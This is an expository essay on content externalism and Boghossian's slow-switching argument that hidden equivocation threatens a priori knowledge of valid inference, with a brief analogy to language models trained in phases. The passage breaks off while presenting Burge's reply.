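# Externalism and A Priori Knowledge of Valid Inference, for Human Thinkers and for Models Trained in Phases

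## Externalism, slow switching and valid inference: the background

Externalism about mental content is the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on the physical and social surroundings where that person has lived. If it is true, two people with identical brains and bodies could still think different things, because they grew up among different substances or among people who use a word differently. Internalism is the opposing view that content depends only on what is inside the thinker. The content of a thought or sentence is what it represents, as opposed to the word or brain state that carries it. For example, the concept water is part of the content of the thought that water is wet. Two people can use the same word for different concepts, and perhaps one person can too.

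That last possibility connects externalism with logic. In the 1990s the philosopher Paul Boghossian argued that externalism undermines the common assumption that people can check simple reasoning just by thinking it over. A thinker whose surroundings have changed unnoticed, he argued, might commit a fallacy that reflection could never reveal. A similar worry may arise for language models, which developers train in stages on different bodies of text.

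### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for externalism was originally about words. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) argues that two traditional assumptions about meaning cannot both be true. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning fixes its extension, the set of things the word is true of. The extension of "rabbit", for example, is the set of rabbits.

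Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth, and whose people speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and taps, which they call "water", has a long and complicated chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell XYZ from H2O. A visiting crew from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets, but would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

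Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, before either planet has the chemistry to find this out. Oscar lives on Earth, and Twin Oscar, his exact duplicate in appearance, feelings and inner monologue, lives on Twin Earth. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" already applies to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, although their psychological states are the same. So psychological state does not fix extension. Anyone who keeps the second assumption, that meaning fixes extension, must conclude that the two men mean different things by "water".

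Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" excluded XYZ even in 1750, because of how people explain such words. A speaker points at a sample and calls it water, and the word then covers whatever is the same liquid as most of what the community calls "water". Oscar would have called a glass of XYZ "water" and been wrong, but it can take a great deal of science to settle whether two samples are the same liquid, and no one alive then could have shown the mistake.

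Putnam also gives an example without science fiction. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and had the same idea of both, roughly that of a large deciduous tree. Yet when he used the word "elm", it still applied to elms, because he relied on other speakers who can tell the trees apart. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour.

All this concerns what words mean. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon carried the point over to thought, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. If Oscar's word applies to H2O, then the belief that Oscar expresses with it is a belief about H2O, and Twin Oscar's matching belief is about something else. Philosophers call Twin Oscar's concept "twater" to keep it apart from the concept water. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not really be exact duplicates.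 Philosophers treat this as an accident of the example, and other examples avoid it.)

### Burge and the rules of a community

The Twin Earth argument depends on a hidden chemical difference. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, reached a similar conclusion by varying only how people use a word.

Burge's argument has three steps. It starts with a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis: that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

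Next, Burge keeps the patient's whole bodily history fixed, including every sound he has heard and uttered, and changes the community around him. In this second situation, doctors, dictionaries and informed lay people also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. Burge judges that the patient there has no thoughts about arthritis, because the word does not mean arthritis in that community and he has had no other way to pick up the notion. He thinks instead about some broader ailment, which later writers have named "tharthritis". The contents of the patient's thoughts therefore differ between the two situations, although he is physically the same in both.

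Burge's argument applies much more widely than Putnam's. It covers any word that a person can partly understand while deferring to others on its correct use, and Burge extends it to words for artefacts, colours, social roles and actions.

Some critics dispute the final step. Kent Bach objected that the patient's odd inferences about thighs are evidence that he has some notion other than arthritis, and Tim Crane argued that a man with the same dispositions in both communities has the same thoughts in both. Burge grants that the patient may also have a private notion that fits his partial understanding. But the patient's response to being corrected supports Burge, because he accepts that he was wrong about arthritis when he could have insisted that he was right about a different disease.

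### Why many philosophers accept externalism

The case for externalism rests mainly on the thought experiments, but it also has some support from theory. Several accounts explain a concept's content by its causal links to things in the world, or by how an interpreter would match a speaker's words to surrounding objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), many such theories more or less entail externalism, though each has difficulties.

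The same entry describes a real case in which "chicory" and "endive" swap denotations between American and British English. A Briton and an American who cannot tell the two plants apart might be internally alike in every relevant respect, yet when each says "Chicory is delicious", they are praising different plants.

Externalism is the majority view among philosophers, but there is no consensus. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 58% of the 1,514 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, and 26% internalism. Some dissenters do not share Putnam's verdict about 1750, and experimental philosophers have found that people's intuitions about such cases vary. Other philosophers accept externalism for one sort of content but add a second, "narrow" sort, which internal duplicates must share.

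### Slow switching

The Twin Earth thought experiment compares two people. Burge later asked what would happen to one person who moved between Earth and Twin Earth without knowing it. Boghossian took up the case, and in *The transparency of mental content revisited* (2010) he calls the traveller Peter.

Peter grows up on Earth, where his word "water" expresses the concept water. One night, while he sleeps, someone moves him to a matching bed in a matching town on Twin Earth, and he never notices the change.

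For the first few days, his word "water" keeps its old content. When he looks at a glass of XYZ and says "That is water", he is thinking of the stuff he grew up with, and his thought is false. Most philosophers on both sides of the debate agree that such a short stay does not change what his word means.

But Peter stays, and for months he drinks XYZ, washes in it and talks about it with neighbours whose word "water" has only ever applied to XYZ. Most externalists agree that after long enough, at least some of his uses of "water" express the concept twater. When he now looks at a glass of XYZ and says "That is water", he says something true, although the sentence and how it feels to think it have not changed.

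No one can name the day on which the meaning of "water" switches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* reports Jane Heal's point that, in the first days, a traveller who tried to explain what he meant by "water" would list samples from both planets: what he bathed in last week, what is in this glass, what he skated on last winter. Heal suggests that the meaning switches as samples from the new planet replace the old ones as the standard for the word. This explains why the switch must be slow, since Peter needs time to collect and remember new samples, but it also means that for a while there may be no definite answer about what he means by "water".

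Philosophers also disagree about what happens to the old concept. The new one may replace it everywhere, even in memory. Or Peter may now have both concepts, express them with the same word, and use the old one when he remembers a lake he saw as a boy. Only the second possibility threatens his reasoning.

People can undergo something like slow switching without travelling between planets. Boghossian observes in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* that, if Burge is right that people's concepts follow the usage of their community, this happens whenever they drift between communities with different linguistic norms without noticing. An example would be a British cook who settles in Chicago and never learns that Americans use "chicory" and "endive" differently. The cook could find out by asking a greengrocer, but that knowledge would be empirical.

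### Validity and equivocation

An argument is valid when its form guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true. The usual specimen is modus ponens:

- If P, then Q.
- P.
- Therefore, Q.

The premises cannot both be true while the conclusion is false, whatever sentences replace the letters, provided each letter stands for the same content wherever it occurs. Textbooks often leave this condition unstated because it is so obvious.

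Equivocation is the fallacy of breaking that condition, by using one word with two contents in an argument that needs a single content. Boghossian quotes a neat example from the philosophers Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye:

- All reindeer have four legs.
- Rudolph is a reindeer.
- So, Rudolph has four legs.

Suppose that "Rudolph" names a reindeer at the zoo in the second line and the keeper in the third. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument has the invalid form "All F are G; a is F; so b is G", although on paper it seems to have the valid form "All F are G; a is F; so a is G". Adding the premise that a is b would make the argument valid, but that premise is false, since the reindeer is not the keeper.

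Somebody who knows both Rudolphs can catch this slip by asking themselves which one they had in mind, without learning any new facts about reindeer or zoos. Philosophers would say that they can discover the fallacy a priori. In many contexts "a priori" covers only what people can know by reason alone, as in mathematics. In the debate about externalism it also covers what they know by introspection, because Boghossian explains it as independence from outer experience. In this sense I can know a priori that I am now thinking about lunch, but not what is in the fridge.

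### What a reasoner may know

A person who reasons by modus ponens may know that every argument of that form is valid. Many philosophers consider this a standard example of a priori knowledge. Slow switching does not threaten this knowledge, since Peter could teach modus ponens competently on either planet.

To know that a particular piece of reasoning has the form, the reasoner must also be right that the sentence after "if" in the first premise has the same content as the second premise. Usually this seems too trivial to count as knowledge, because the words are the same and the reasoner means them in the same way. Externalism challenges this because it implies that the same words can differ in content even when they feel the same to the reasoner.

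Knowing that an argument is valid is also different from knowing that its conclusion is true. A valid argument with a false premise can have a false conclusion, and an invalid argument can have a true one. Even validity and well-supported premises may not be enough for someone to learn the conclusion from the argument. In *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, Wright (2003) calls an argument "cogent" only if someone could come to learn its conclusion through it. An argument is not cogent if someone must already have support for the conclusion in order to support the premises.

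Philosophers disagree about how much the second sort of knowledge matters. People often draw good inferences without judging that they are valid, and Boghossian has defended the view that basic inference can be "blind" in this way and still justified. Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, replies that a justification for inferring by a logical law is worthless unless the reasoner can also be justified in claiming that the inference is valid. On Demont's view, a thinker who could not tell whether an argument equivocated would lack something necessary for reasoning. If blind inference can be justified, however, the thinker might still be justified in drawing the conclusion as long as the contents did in fact match.

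### How a language model learns in phases

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A fixed table assigns each token a number, and the model receives text only as a sequence of these numbers.

How the model processes tokens depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these weights. The training program takes a passage from the data, has the model compute probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The error is zero if p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the whole process an enormous number of times.

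Developers train models in phases. The first and largest, pretraining, uses a vast mixture of web pages, books and computer code. Fine-tuning then uses smaller, more selective datasets, such as example answers to questions or the documents of one profession. In some later phases, the model produces its own answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

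Each phase starts from the weights that the last one left behind and goes on changing them. There is no separate store for what the model learned in pretraining and what it learned later, and the procedure attaches no label to a weight to record which phase set it. (Some methods of fine-tuning freeze the original weights and train a small additional set, but the model still computes its output from both together.)

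The table of tokens normally stays the same between training phases. Suppose a developer pretrains a model mostly on American text and then fine-tunes it on the recipes of a British grocer. American and British writers use "chicory" for different plants, but the word enters the model as the same number, or the same short sequence of numbers, in both phases. The neighbouring words do affect what the model computes from that input, so a recipe that mentions Yorkshire may produce different internal activity from one that mentions Ohio. Philosophers disagree about whether the word has any content at all for the model.

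## Boghossian's argument that externalism hides some fallacies from the thinker

Boghossian first published the argument in 1992, in a paper called *Externalism and Inference*. Boghossian (1994), in *The Transparency of Mental Content*, set it out at greater length, and he has since restated it several times in reply to critics. Its main character is the traveller Peter, who has lived on both Earth and Twin Earth without knowing it. In outline, it has four premises:

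1. If externalism is true, a thinker like Peter can have two concepts that he expresses with the same word, and be unable to discover by reflection that there are two.
2. Such a thinker will sometimes make simple fallacious inferences, and reflection will not reveal the fallacy to him.
3. A rational thinker can avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone.
4. Such a thinker can be fully rational, since all he lacks is information about his surroundings.

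If externalism is true, premises 1 and 2 imply that Peter cannot avoid certain simple fallacies by reflection. Premise 3 then implies that he is not rational, but premise 4 implies that he may be perfectly rational. Anyone who accepts all four premises must therefore reject externalism.

Faria (2009), in *Unsafe reasoning*, reads the argument as an attempt to refute externalism. Boghossian himself concluded more cautiously in 1994 that externalism conflicts with how people ordinarily understand rationality, and that one or the other has to change. He also doubted that any theory of content would fully meet the standard that this understanding sets.

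### The two transparency theses

That standard is that thinkers can compare the contents of their own thoughts just by reflecting on them. If I think that Paris is large and then that Paris is old, I seem to know, without any research, that I have thought about one city twice. Boghossian calls this feature transparency. He follows the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that anyone who attaches a meaning to each of two words must know whether the meanings are the same. Struble (2012), in *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*, recounts Boghossian's claim that Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell believed much the same, but that neither they nor Dummett explicitly defended it. Boghossian thinks it seemed too obvious to need defending, because the ordinary notion of a rational person depends on it.

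He divides the assumption into two theses:

- **Transparency of sameness:** if two of a thinker's thoughts have the same content, the thinker can know a priori that they do.
- **Transparency of difference:** if two of a thinker's thoughts have different contents, the thinker can know a priori that they do.

In his most recent restatement, Boghossian adopts a narrower version from Sainsbury and Tye. It covers only thoughts the thinker is currently having, and only thinkers whose introspection is working normally. So someone who muddles two ideas because they are drunk, or because they have forgotten what they thought last week, is not a counterexample.

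The two theses are independent. A person might notice every difference between their concepts and still sometimes mistake one concept for two, or might always recognize when a concept is the same and still sometimes mistake two concepts for one. Boghossian argues that externalism allows both mistakes.

### Taking one concept for two

His first example of a failure of sameness comes from Saul Kripke. A different man called Peter, who never leaves Earth, hears Ignace Paderewski play and comes to believe that Paderewski is a great pianist. Later he sees the Polish prime minister, Paderewski, at a political rally. He is convinced that no politician could be a great musician, so he concludes that the Paderewski at the rally is not a great pianist. In fact the pianist and the prime minister were the same man.

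Whether the thinker has used the same concept twice depends on how names work. Millianism is the view that the meaning of a name is the person or thing it stands for. If Millianism is right, his two uses of "Paderewski" have the same meaning, and he believes that Paderewski both is and is not a great pianist. He could not discover this by introspection, because he would have to learn from Polish history that both uses refer to the same man.

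An opponent could blame this result on Millianism, a controversial theory. But Brian Loar showed that the same result can arise if one accepts externalism and thinks of concepts as Frege did, as ways of thinking about things. Boghossian illustrates this with a sheltered boy named Paul. Paul's French nanny teaches him "chat", the French word for cat, but he never sees one. He learns to agree that all chats have tails. Then he visits his English cousins, who own a tailless Manx cat, and he learns to agree that not all cats have tails.

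Paul relies on competent French speakers for the correct use of "chat". By Burge's standards, then, he expresses the concept cat when he says "chat", just as the patient who misunderstood arthritis still had the concept arthritis. So Paul believes both that all cats have tails and that not all cats do. He will not notice the contradiction, however hard he thinks about it.

Thinkers like Paul will also reject valid inferences. Suppose his nanny has told him that all chats purr, and his cousins tell him that Felix is a cat. It follows that Felix purrs. Paul would refuse to draw this conclusion, and think he was being careful, because he believes chats and cats are different things.

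### Taking two concepts for one

The traveller Peter makes the opposite mistake. After long enough on Twin Earth, he has two concepts, water and twater, but believes he has only one, which he expresses with "water".

As a result, Peter will see contradictions where there are none. Suppose that XYZ, the liquid called "water" on Twin Earth, contains no hydrogen. Peter learned at school on Earth that water contains hydrogen, and he now reads in a Twin Earth textbook that "water contains no hydrogen". Both claims are true because they are about different liquids, but Peter will think that they contradict each other, and he may well give up a true belief.

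He will also accept invalid inferences as valid. This effect matters most for the argument, and Kripke's examples do not produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* compares Peter with another of Kripke's characters, Pierre, who does not realise that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. Peter instead mistakes two different things for one, and only this kind of mistake leads a thinker to equivocate.

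### Why Peter would keep both concepts

All this assumes that Peter still has the concept water after years on Twin Earth, alongside the concept twater. Boghossian calls this view cohabitation.

Boghossian's main reason for thinking that Peter has both the concept water and the concept twater is memory. Suppose Peter remembers standing by a lake on Earth as a boy. It seems natural to say that he is remembering water, because H2O filled the lake and his experience of it produced the memory. Externalists hold that Peter's remarks about the glass in front of him have come to concern twater because of his contact with XYZ. By similar reasoning, they should expect the memory to still be about H2O. In a simplified picture, then, Peter uses the concept water when he recalls his life on Earth and the concept twater when he thinks about his present surroundings.

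The alternative also has the odd consequence that Peter's correct childhood memory of the lake would become false just because he lived somewhere else for a few years. If the concept of twater had replaced the concept of water everywhere in Peter's thinking, he would now remember twater in the lake, and there was none. Boghossian finds this an implausible view of what concepts people have. Burge, who rejects Boghossian's conclusion about reasoning, agrees with him about cohabitation.

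However, Boghossian himself points out an awkward consequence of cohabitation. People who have two concepts can normally combine them. Someone who has the concepts coriander and diamond can ask whether coriander is diamond, although the question is silly. Peter cannot deliberately ask himself whether twater is water, because he does not know that he has two concepts. Even if the thought came to him by accident, he would take it for the trivial thought that water is water. Perhaps people can have concepts that they are unable to combine, or perhaps Peter does not really have both. Boghossian leaves the matter open and assumes cohabitation for the sake of the argument. Premise 1 therefore has good support from the case of memory but remains open to dispute.

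### The Pavarotti inference

Boghossian's best-known example of a hidden fallacy concerns an opera singer. In the 1992 version, which Pérez Otero (2010), in *El debate entre externistas e internistas acerca de la racionalidad inferencial*, retells in detail, Peter is a keen opera-goer who once saw Luciano Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo in New Zealand. The sight made a deep impression on him. Years later someone moves him to Twin Earth, where there is a Twin Pavarotti, and he stays long enough that when he talks about singers there, his word "Pavarotti" refers to the local man. One evening he hears Twin Pavarotti in concert. The next day he thinks:

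- Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
- The singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti.
- So, the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

The opening line comes from Peter's memory of the man in the lake. "Pavarotti" therefore refers to the tenor on Earth, and the line is true. The next line is about last night's concert, so "Pavarotti" refers to Twin Pavarotti, and this line is true as well. But the conclusion is false, because the man Peter heard last night has never been to Lake Taupo. (Pérez Otero suggests imagining that Twin Earth has no Lake Taupo of its own. Otherwise the name of the lake might change its reference too.)

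The inference seems to Peter to have the valid form "a is F; b is a; so b is F", but its actual form is "a is F; b is c; so b is F", which is invalid.

In the case of the two Rudolphs, a reasoner who knew both could have caught the mistake by asking which one they meant. Peter can ask himself which Pavarotti he means, but he will answer "Pavarotti, of course". As Faria says, Peter could correct the fallacy only by investigating his surroundings and his past, and it is hard to imagine how he would begin. The two planets look exactly alike, and he has no old flight ticket in his jacket to make him suspicious.

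Boghossian later gave a version that depends on the word "water":

- Anyone who floats on water gets wet.
- Pavarotti has floated on water.
- So, Pavarotti has got wet.

Here both uses of "Pavarotti" refer to the man on Earth. Suppose that the general claim in the opening line is about the liquid that Peter now sees people bathing in. It then means that anyone who floats on twater gets wet. The line about Pavarotti comes from memory and is about water. The contents of the inference are therefore:

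- Anyone who floats on twater gets wet.
- Pavarotti has floated on water.
- So, Pavarotti has got wet.

In this case every line is true, including the conclusion, but the inference is invalid because its form is "All F are G; a is H; so a is G". Nothing in the premises connects floating on water with getting wet. Peter might reason like this for the rest of his life without it leading him to a false belief about who got wet.

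In 2010, Boghossian used an example that does lead to a false conclusion. Peter remembers a lake on Earth and thinks it contained water. He looks at a lake on Twin Earth and thinks it contains water too. He concludes that both lakes contain water. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false whichever concept "water" expresses in it, because one lake contains only H2O and the other only XYZ.

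### Why the example should not depend on a name

Boghossian (2014), in *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"*, explains why he thinks it matters a great deal whether Peter's mistake concerns a singer or a liquid.

If the problem arose only with names, externalists could answer it easily. Since Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, many philosophers have regarded names as mere tags for people and things, and expect transparency to fail for names. Externalists could also cite a precedent. Someone might see an apple that looks wholesome and later see a worm hole on its other side, without realising that it is the same apple. They would then believe of one apple both that it is wholesome and that it is not, but no one would call them irrational.

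Philosophers call such beliefs "de re", meaning that they are defined by the object they are about, not by how the person thinks of it. When people judge how rational someone is, they ignore conflicts between de re beliefs. An externalist could treat beliefs that involve names the same way. Peter's error about Pavarotti would then not count against his rationality, and premise 3 would not apply to it. Boghossian considers this a reasonable option, since most of science can do without proper names.

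The same treatment would not work for "water". Unlike a mere tag, a general term has some descriptive meaning as well as a set of things it applies to, and general terms occur in nearly all thoughts. If externalists excluded all beliefs involving them, almost no beliefs would be left for assessing someone's rationality. So Boghossian needs to show that transparency fails for general terms too, and he offers the examples of the two lakes and the floating tenor to show this.

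Boghossian was replying to Pérez Otero, who had suggested that the Pavarotti example favours externalism because people's externalist intuitions are especially strong about names. This suggestion is much weaker when the example is about water instead.

### What Peter still knows

The argument challenges Peter's knowledge that a particular inference of his has a valid form, not his knowledge of logic. Pérez Otero reports that Boghossian draws this distinction himself in a note to the 1992 paper, saying that externalism is compatible with a priori knowledge of which forms are valid. Externalists therefore cannot answer him just by pointing out that Peter knows logic. The claim at issue, which Boghossian calls the apriority of our logical abilities, is that people can tell a priori whether a particular inference of theirs is valid, at least when it has only a few simple premises.

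Peter can miss the fallacy even though he knows, in one sense, exactly what he is thinking. Burge has pointed out that some thoughts about one's own thoughts cannot be mistaken. When Peter thinks "I am thinking that there is water in this glass", he describes his thought using the concept twater, because his word "water" now expresses that concept. The thought he is describing also contains twater, so the description must be correct. But this guarantee covers only one thought at a time. Peter can correctly describe his memory of the lake, and then what he sees in the glass, without knowing whether the two thoughts involve the same concept. Boghossian called such self-knowledge "hollow", because it does not give people the control over their reasoning that they expect from knowing their own minds.

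The worry is not confined to travellers. Faria (2021), in *Time, Thought, and Vulnerability*, sets out a simple inference with a small number on each use of a name:

- F(a₁)
- G(a₂)
- So, something is both F and G.

The inference is valid if a₁ and a₂ refer to the same thing, as they do in a friendly environment, and fallacious if they refer to different things. Both situations seem the same to the reasoner. A traveller may wrongly assume that his environment is friendly and draw the conclusion. Someone who has never left home may take the possibility of a switch seriously and refuse to draw a conclusion that does follow. Faria thinks both have lost some of their ability to reason.

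Whether someone who has never been switched, and never thinks about switching, knows a priori that their inference is valid depends on what knowledge requires. If they must be able to rule out by reflection that they are in Peter's position, they do not know it, since Peter's reflections would be exactly like theirs. If it is enough that they are right and live in a place where such switches do not happen, they may well know it. Peter's case does not settle which account is correct.

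### Errors of reasoning and errors of fact

Peter clearly makes a mistake. To determine what kind, Boghossian first distinguishes between lacking information about the world and mishandling the information one has, and he counts only mishandling it as irrational.

He illustrates this with an imagined operation. Someone secretly removes a person's brain, keeps it alive in a vat, and connects it to a computer that keeps the person's experiences going as usual. Most of what this person now believes about their surroundings is false, yet they reason as well as they did the day before. It would even be irrational for them to start believing they were in a vat, although they would then have far more true beliefs.

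So a rational person can have a great many false beliefs. They can even have beliefs that could not possibly be true together. Boghossian compares these sentences:

- Water boils at 100 degrees.
- H2O does not boil at 100 degrees.
- Water does not boil at 100 degrees.

Someone might believe that water boils at 100 degrees and that H2O does not. Because water is H2O, these beliefs cannot both be true in any possible situation, so they are inconsistent. But a person who knows little chemistry could rationally hold both. Believing that water boils at 100 degrees and that water does not is different, because those beliefs contradict each other. Boghossian defines two thoughts as contradictory when they are inconsistent and one is the negation of the other, that is, the same thought with a "not" attached.

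It is not obvious why this difference should matter so much, since the beliefs in either pair cannot both be true. Sainsbury and Tye suggest that contradictions are an especially manifest kind of inconsistency. Boghossian thinks this is right but too weak, because a thinker must be able to find contradictions by reflection alone. If finding them required more information about the world, a thinker who overlooked one would only lack information, like the person who had not learned that water is H2O, and there would be no reason to call her irrational.

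(Boghossian has simple cases in mind. A contradiction may be so long and complicated that nobody would notice it, but a thinker with enough time and memory could still discover it by reflection.)

He makes the same point about inference. If there is water in a glass, there must be H2O in it, but "There is water in the glass, so there is H2O in the glass" is not a logically valid inference, and someone can fail to draw it without reasoning badly. Good reasoners need to recognise inferences that are valid because of their form, but not every inference whose premises guarantee its conclusion.

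Transparency matters here because, to find a contradiction, a thinker has to recognise that the same thought occurs twice, once with a "not". If she cannot recognise this by reflection, she cannot find the contradiction by reflection either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a scientist in 1750 hears the suggestion that water is H2O and rejects it. If the content of the concepts water and H2O is simply the substance they stand for, the scientist has judged that water is not identical with itself. That would be absurd, but surely the scientist has only made a mistake about chemistry.

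Frege's theory of thoughts rules this out. Frege held that two thoughts are different if a rational person could accept one and reject the other. A rational person could accept that water boils at 100 degrees and deny that H2O does, so these are different thoughts about the same substance, and she is not contradicting herself. On this theory, a thinker can always tell by reflection whether two of her thoughts are the same. But externalists distinguish thoughts partly by the thinker's relations to her environment, so they cannot guarantee that a rational person can always tell them apart.

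Struble objects that Boghossian's examples support only a more modest requirement. People expect each other to avoid simple fallacies, and they call someone who equivocates irrational. But the examples that make this expectation seem reasonable all come from normal life, not from cases like travel to Twin Earth. Perhaps rationality requires only that a thinker be able to avoid simple fallacies by reflection in normal situations. Struble calls content that meets this lower standard "translucent".

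Neither the apple with a worm hole nor the brain in the vat decides between the two requirements. People often encounter the same object twice without realising it, so the apple case is a normal one, and conflicts between de re beliefs fail Struble's lower standard as well as Boghossian's higher one. The brain in the vat shows that someone can remain rational in very strange surroundings, but not that their reasoning must then actually obey the laws of logic. It might be enough that they reason in a way that would obey those laws in a normal environment.

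This is a serious gap in the case for premise 3. How much it helps externalists depends on how unusual Peter's situation is. Struble considers such switches highly abnormal. But if Boghossian is right that people also acquire two concepts for one word when they drift between communities that use it differently, hidden equivocation may be fairly common. Externalists who accept Burge's view of how communities fix concepts will then find it harder to dismiss Peter's case as abnormal.

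### An inconsistent triad

In his latest statement of the problem, Boghossian reduces it to three claims that cannot all be true:

- **Logical Rationality:** a rational person is able to avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by introspection alone.
- **Illogical Peter:** Peter is not able to avoid them by introspection alone.
- **Rational Peter:** Peter is fully rational.

Logical Rationality states what distinguishes bad reasoning from bad luck with the facts. Illogical Peter follows from externalism together with cohabitation and the examples of hidden equivocation. Boghossian supports Rational Peter by comparing Peter with a second man who has had exactly the same experiences and thinks in exactly the same way, but has lived on Earth all his life. When this man reasons about Pavarotti and Lake Taupo, his inference is valid. In the 1992 paper, as Faria quotes it, Boghossian calls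 it "implausible in the extreme" to say that two such men differ in their capacity to reason.

Boghossian now grants that any theory of concepts, not only an externalist one, has to deal with failures of transparency. But every way of dealing with Peter's case involves giving up one of the three claims.

Tye and Burge both reject Illogical Peter. Tye thinks the new concept displaces the old one, while Burge thinks, as Stephen Schiffer had also proposed, that memory keeps a concept fixed during an inference. Robert Stalnaker also tries to clear Peter of the fallacy, by changing the account of what ascribing a thought to someone involves. Roy Sorensen and Faria give up Rational Peter because they think rationality is partly a matter of luck and Peter has been unlucky. Sainsbury and Tye, in their later book, instead give up Logical Rationality and allow that a rational person can commit a simple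 fallacy. Internalists reject Illogical Peter because they think the content that matters for reasoning does not depend on Peter's surroundings, so moving him to Twin Earth cannot have made his inferences invalid.

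## The reply that the switched thinker does not equivocate

If Peter's inference about Pavarotti is valid, externalists can agree with Boghossian that Peter is rational and that rational people can avoid simple fallacies by reflection. They then have to explain how two uses of "Pavarotti" with such different histories can have the same content, or why the difference does not make the inference invalid.

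Even a good explanation of why Peter does not equivocate might leave him unable to tell that his reasoning is valid. Suppose some feature of human memory happens to stop people from equivocating. Peter would then never commit the fallacy, but only because of his memory, and he might learn no more about his inferences by reflection than before. So each explanation below raises the further question of whether Peter gains a priori knowledge that his inference is valid or only avoids the fallacy.

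### The old concept is gone

Michael Tye replied in 1998 that Peter no longer has his old concepts. On this view, as Boghossian describes it, each slow switch completely replaces one set of concepts with the other. This is displacement, the alternative to cohabitation. After enough time on Twin Earth, Peter's word "Pavarotti" refers to Twin Pavarotti even when he is recalling the swimmer in the lake. His inference is now:

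- Twin Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
- The singer I heard yesterday is Twin Pavarotti.
- So, the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

This argument is valid, but its first premise is false, because Twin Pavarotti never swam there. Peter has therefore made a factual error, as any rational person can.

Displacement also changes the verdict on the Twin Earth textbook that seemed to contradict Peter's chemistry lessons. If he has only the concept twater, his old belief has become the false belief that twater contains hydrogen. The textbook does contradict that belief, and he is right to think that he must reject one or the other. But then a true belief that he held for good reasons has become false, as would his childhood memory of the lake.

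Peter Ludlow defended a similar view of memory by appealing to externalism itself. Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, sets out the argument. According to Ludlow, externalists hold that after a slow switch a thinker's current surroundings determine the contents of his thoughts. Memories have contents too. So the current surroundings also determine what a memory is about, at the moment when the thinker recalls it. (Ludlow was answering an earlier argument of Boghossian's, about whether people can know what they used to think.)

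Critics objected that this would ruin memory. Hofmann wrote that it would become "an empty, absurd faculty", since it could no longer bring back the thoughts people once had. Ludlow answered that no single memory changes from true to false, because one memory disappears and another with a different content replaces it. He added that the job of memory is to give people information about the past in terms that suit their present surroundings, not to record contents.

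Kraay argues that this cannot be right either, because a thought about twater is not about the lake that Peter saw as a boy. The lake held H2O, and the concept he used at the time was water. Ludlow later conceded that such memories are literally false, but maintained that they are useful. If someone learned on Earth that it is possible to drown in water, memory will give them the useful belief that it is possible to drown in twater. This defence works for general beliefs that are true of both liquids, but not for Peter's memory of who swam in Lake Taupo.

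It is also hard to see how contact with a new substance could displace an old concept, though it can easily add a new one, as Gibbons (1996) observes in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*. He also argues that one person can use a single name for two people during the same period. Suppose you have two lookalike cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of the family, and you think they are one man. At dinner with your mother's relatives, you remember seeing Vinnie dance at an aunt's wedding, and you say "Vinnie sure can dance". Later that evening, you say the same thing to your father's relatives, but you are remembering a different party and, without realising it, the other Vinnie.

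Gibbons thinks you referred to one cousin at dinner and to the other afterwards, since your memories, the conversation and your listeners all favour that reading. If so, a thought's history can determine whom it is about, even when the thinker notices no difference. Then there is no obvious reason why Peter's memory of the man in the lake should come to be about someone else.

Burge, too, wrote that he had always assumed cohabitation and had thought displacement "clearly implausible". But Kraay points out that both sides make empirical claims about memory without scientific evidence, and Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that the whole debate has overlooked what scientists know about memory.

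If displacement were true, Peter might well know a priori that his inference is valid. No one who had completed a switch would have two such concepts under one word, so his belief that "Pavarotti" stands for one man throughout would be correct, and not by accident. Externalists who think that a reliably true belief can be knowledge could say that he knows it. This account would not cover the switch itself, when, as Jane Heal noted, a traveller would explain "water" by pointing to samples from both planets. It would also not help Paul, the boy who thinks that chats and cats are different animals, because he mistakes one concept for two.

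### Later uses take their content from earlier ones

Burge accepts that Peter has both concepts, but denies that he mixes them within a single inference. Stephen Schiffer first proposed this sort of reply in 1992, and Burge developed it in 1998. They compare a repeated word to a pronoun. A version of the floating inference by Sainsbury and Tye, which Boghossian quotes, shows how this would work:

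- Anyone who floats on water gets wet.
- Pavarotti has floated on it.
- So, Pavarotti has got wet.

The word "it" refers to whatever "water" refers to in the line before, so the argument cannot switch from one liquid to another. On Burge's view, the same is true when Peter repeats the word "water". He keeps whichever concept he starts with until he reaches the conclusion.

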